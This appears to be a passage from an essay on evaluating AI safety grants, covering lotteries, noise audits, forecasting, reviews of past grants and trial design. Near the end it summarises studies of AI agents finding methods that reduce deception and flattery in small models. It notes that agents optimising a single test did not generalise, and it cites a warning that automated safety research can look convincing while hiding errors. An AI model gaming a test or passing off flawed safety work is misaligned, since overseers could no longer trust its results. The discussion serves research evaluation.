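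For 20 grants of $300,000, that gain is worth about $720,000, or $18,000 for each of the 40 extra reviews, so the funder should pay for them. For 20 grants of $10,000, the gain is worth $600 per review, which might not cover an expert's time. A lottery is therefore most useful for small grants, for decisions where delay is harmful, and for questions on which reviewers have nothing more to learn.

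The funder has other options for a large grant. If it could find out with one phone call whether the lie-detector team has access to a model's internals, it should make the call. It could also try to raise more money. The Long-Term Future Fund published disguised examples of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, so that donors could see what extra money would fund.

A lottery discards information, because even a weak preference among reviewers may be right slightly more often than chance, as the calculation shows. But a lottery stops a shared bias, such as a liking for famous universities, from deciding near-ties. It doesn't help applicants whom the same bias has already kept out of the draw.

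Another objection is that applicants may do less work if a barely adequate proposal has the same chance as a much better one. Most of the New Zealand respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. They might behave differently if every grant were awarded by lottery, but a partial lottery still gives them a reason to aim for the group funded without a draw.

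Losing a draw can also do lasting damage in a small field. A university researcher who misses out on £10,000 still has a job, but an independent AI safety team that misses out on $300,000 may break up. A funder can reduce the damage by telling the losers that chance decided, letting them enter the next round without a new application, and telling other funders that their proposals were good enough. It should leave a proposal out of the draw until the judges have settled any serious dispute about the harm it could do.

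## Testing whether the method improves the choices

A new form or formula can make a funder's decisions look more careful without making them better. To check whether it helps, the funder can spend a few days measuring how consistent its evaluators are, but measuring the results of its decisions takes years.

### A noise audit

USApp's *Book Review* of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) describes the cheapest check, a noise audit, in which the same people judge several cases and someone studies how their judgements differ. Suppose three evaluators score four applications out of ten without talking to each other:

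| Application | Anna | Bilal | Dina | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Replication | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Study of hiding | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Training course | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluator's average | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Two evaluators picked at random differ by two points on average. The funder measures the spread by averaging the variances of the three scores for each application (2, 0.67, 4.67 and 0.67). The average is 2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Calculating from only three scores slightly understates the spread in a larger pool of evaluators, and the usual correction raises the standard deviation to 1.7.

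strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* divides this noise into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise comes from some evaluators being more generous than others, as Anna is here, and it accounts for a third of the variance. It matters most when different people score different applications, and the funder can remove it by adjusting for each person's average. Pattern noise comes from disagreement about particular applications. Even after adjusting for averages, Bilal would give the study of hiding a 3 while Anna and Dina would give it a 6. He may have noticed a flaw or he may just dislike theory, so the funder should ask him.

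One person's judgements of the same case can also vary, which is called occasion noise. A funder can measure it by slipping a few old applications into a later round. If Bilal now scores the study of hiding at 6, his earlier score of 2 probably didn't reflect a settled view.

People tend to underestimate how much their judgements of the same case differ. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein found that an insurance company's underwriters typically set premiums 55% apart for the same customers, about five times the difference that most of the staff expected. UChicago News cites a 1981 study in which 200 judges considered 16 hypothetical cases and all agreed on a prison term in only three. Unanimity among 200 people is a demanding standard, so the average difference between two judges would be more informative.

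If four evaluators each spend an hour on each of 20 applications, an audit takes 80 hours and costs $12,000 at $150 an hour. Repeating it with a new scoring form would show whether the form reduces noise, but not whether the scores are right.

### Recording reasons and forecasts

Before anyone knows the result of a grant, evaluators should write down why they support it and what they expect to happen. Suppose a committee funds the lie detector because it expects the method to work on much more advanced models, and a company then adopts it because it is cheap. Without a record, the committee could easily remember this as a success it had predicted.

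Prieto reports that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers made three to eight predictions per write-up, and the foundation gave each grantmaker a chart comparing their stated probabilities with what happened. Such charts take a long time to become informative. If events a grantmaker calls 90% likely happen only 80% of the time, she needs about 85 forecasts at that level to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. She needs more if several forecasts are about the same grant, because they may all fail for the same reason.

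To avoid the biases in Open Philanthropy's record, a colleague of the grantmaker should score each prediction on a fixed date, rather than the grantmaker scoring it when the grant comes up for renewal.

### Looking back at old grants

A funder can also ask an outsider to check what became of its grants. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them, relying mostly on quick online searches. It left out five other grants because of perceived conflicts of interest.

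| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but in his table, 48% of the grants and 41% of the money went to projects that did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear grants also succeeded, the share of grants would be 74%. This is plausible, because when he followed up with some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

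The categories also depend on what the reviewer thinks the fund expected. The fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which is hard to measure. The audience might also have grown without the grant.

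Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better, which could help funders choose whom to fund. He kept most of his individual assessments private, partly because a mistaken public verdict could harm a grantee. Some of the fund's managers saw them and found them at least somewhat useful.

Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in February 2021, gave an insider's account of how its process went wrong when she stepped down in 2023. The fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023. Its managers generally worked on it for only 3 to 10 hours a week. By default, one manager investigated each application, and the chair often gave a second opinion. Bergal also stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants because the managers were overwhelmed with applications.

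She thought that trade was worth making and the fund had done good overall, and she named several grants she considered great. Her account is good evidence about the workload, but it can't show how well the fund chose. With one investigator per application and few written reports, others would also have found it harder to find out. Years earlier, one of the managers had planned to check on past grants when the same people reapplied, but that would miss everyone who gave up.

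A list of successes is even weaker evidence. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme, in which chosen individuals make grants. Its leading example is $143,000 that helped start the research organisation Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation and received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. One success can justify a whole programme if it is valuable enough, but Coefficient's grant is another funder's opinion of the work, and Timaeus might have found its first $143,000 elsewhere. A better review would cover all the largest grants and a random sample of the others, and have two outsiders rate each one independently.

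### Following up rejected applicants

A funder can follow up a random sample of the applicants it rejects instead of all of them. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 600 more applications than it funded in the year to March 2023, and could have contacted 60 of the unfunded applicants, chosen at random.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding threshold is particularly useful for measuring the effect of a grant. Their proposals were about equally good, so if the funded applicants did much better, the money probably made the difference. This comparison doesn't show whether high scores predict success.

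A funder can test the scores by funding a few proposals it would otherwise reject, chosen at random after removing any that could do harm. Suppose it believes only 20% of rejected projects would succeed. If it funds ten and five or more succeed, it should doubt its method, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if its estimate were right. With grants of $30,000 each, the test costs $300,000, though some of that money will buy useful work.

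### Training, feedback and teamwork

A funder can also try to improve its evaluators. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on two years of the group's experiments with 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

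The researchers randomly assigned people to forecast with or without training, and alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to use reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Team members shared information and criticised each other's reasoning online. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into teams of "superforecasters".

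The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are halved to match the 0-to-1 scale used for Open Philanthropy.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
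| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by 8%. Working in a team without training improved them by 18%, and doing both improved them by 28%. The first-year figures were similar, at 10%, 18% and 25%. The superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone (lower is better), but this comparison wasn't randomised. The superforecasters were the best forecasters to begin with, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

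Muehlhauser was especially impressed by a 2016 analysis by Chang and colleagues that covered all four years of the tournament. Trained people working alone scored 6–12% better than untrained ones. People who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, so experience and a running score didn't seem to be enough to improve accuracy. Because everyone could see their scores, we can't tell from this experiment how much the feedback helped.

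Muehlhauser also describes how Royal Dutch Shell trained its geologists. They received files on old drilling sites without the results, estimated the chance of finding oil, and then learned what had happened. The geologists reportedly became well calibrated. A funder could train new grantmakers the same way, using old grants they don't know about, and they would get feedback within days that usually takes years.

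Similar gains seem plausible when grantmakers predict whether a team will hire someone or publish by a certain date, but much less so when they predict which agendas will matter. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and had clear answers, while an agenda may give no clear feedback for a decade. Teams of AI safety researchers may also share the same mistakes.

The gain may be smaller for people who are already well calibrated. Calibration error accounted for only about 0.004 of Open Philanthropy's Brier score of 0.217, so training that only corrected overconfidence could improve the score by at most 2%. Any larger gain would require predicting more accurately which events will happen, which probably takes more research on each grant. A 45-minute course is still short enough to be worth trying.

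### Why a direct trial needs so many grants

The most convincing test would assign applications at random to the old method or the new one, fund each method's choices, and count the successes. Suppose 50% of grants succeed under the old method and 60% under the new one. The number of grants needed for each method is roughly:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor of 7.85 is set so that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For success rates of 50% and 60%, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390.

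The trial therefore needs about 780 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund would take three years to make that many at its pace in the year to March 2023. Coefficient would take three and a half years at its 2025 pace of 226 AI safety grants, a figure reported by the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The funder then has to wait for the results, and the field may have changed by the time they arrive. If the funder only cares about great successes, and the new method raises their rate from 2% to 4%, the trial needs about 1,140 grants per method.

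Several changes make a trial smaller:

- **Grade the results.** If outside reviewers score how well each project turned out, and the scores follow a bell curve, an equivalent improvement takes about 245 grants per method.
- **Apply both methods to every application.** The funder then only has to follow up the grants on which they disagree. If 70% of their choices are the same, a ten-point overall advantage means a 33-point advantage among the rest. About 34 grants chosen by each method alone would be enough to detect that.
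- **Accept weaker evidence.** If two methods cost the same, the funder can simply use the one that does better. With 100 grants each, the better method would come out ahead about 92% of the time.

The second design also shows how ambitious the ten-point goal is. Two sensible methods will usually agree on the strongest proposals, so one would have to choose far better among the rest to raise the overall success rate by ten points. A funder that expects a smaller gain would do better to test a single step, for example by checking whether a new form makes scores more consistent or forecasts more accurate.

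How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much money a funder gives away. According to the bulletin, Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety grants and gave $400 million in 2025, or $5.7 million per person. Even if moving one of them from grantmaking to testing lost the full value of $5.7 million in grants, the testing would only need to make the remaining grants about 1.5% more valuable to make up for it. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away only $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Spending ten extra hours on each of its 878 applications would have cost $1.3 million at $150 an hour, or 14% of the grant money. A small funder should probably stick to noise audits and short follow-ups.

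### When to try the idea instead

Testing a project is sometimes better than continuing to assess the proposal. Suppose the lie detector has a 40% chance of working on today's models. If it works, it is worth as much to the funder as $600,000 spent elsewhere. Its expected value is $240,000, so the funder should reject a request for $300,000.

A 100-hour pilot would cost $15,000 at $150 an hour. Suppose 80% of detectors that will eventually work pass the pilot, and 25% of those that won't work also pass. A pass raises the chance of success to 68% and the expected value to about $409,000, so the funder should make the grant if the detector passes. The pilot is worth about $36,000 on average, after subtracting its cost and allowing for the 53% chance that the detector fails it.

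Suppose the funder pays for another expert review instead, and the reviewer favours 55% of detectors that will work and 45% of those that won't. A favourable review would raise the chance of success to only 45%. The funder would reject the proposal either way, so the review would be a waste of money. A pilot is better when a quick experiment can answer the main question and the answer could change the decision.

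AI agents can now run some pilots cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processor, so five agents working for the maximum of 48 hours would cost less than $1,000.

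The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so a funder should judge a pilot by several tests.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of AI safety experience, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The agents had an advantage, because they could learn from failed attempts and the researchers couldn't, and because their best score was the highest of about 150. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, which is the more useful result for funders. The scoring was strict, since an idea that failed to improve on even one test scored zero overall. But the researchers had all published on the problem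 in question, so even a specialist's plausible idea needs testing.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results either. For narrow problems like these, a funder may gain little from choosing carefully among ideas it can try for a few dollars. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Agents do much worse on open-ended questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, but the agents' own reviews found many of the same faults.

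The agents started with promising ideas but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial data sets. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. If an agent runs a pilot and reports that the lie detector doesn't work, the funder should therefore check how many statements the agent used before rejecting the proposal.

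A positive result can also mislead. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The danger is greatest where nobody has a reliable way to check the answer. Chen and colleagues had established tests for each behaviour, but there is no such test of whether a method will work on much more advanced systems.

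If a funder requires a pilot from every applicant, it will favour agendas that give quick, measurable results and people who can afford to work unpaid. It can remove the bias towards people who can work unpaid by paying for the pilots. For theory and policy work, it can make a small first grant to see whether the team delivers, but it will still have to judge the agenda's importance by argument.
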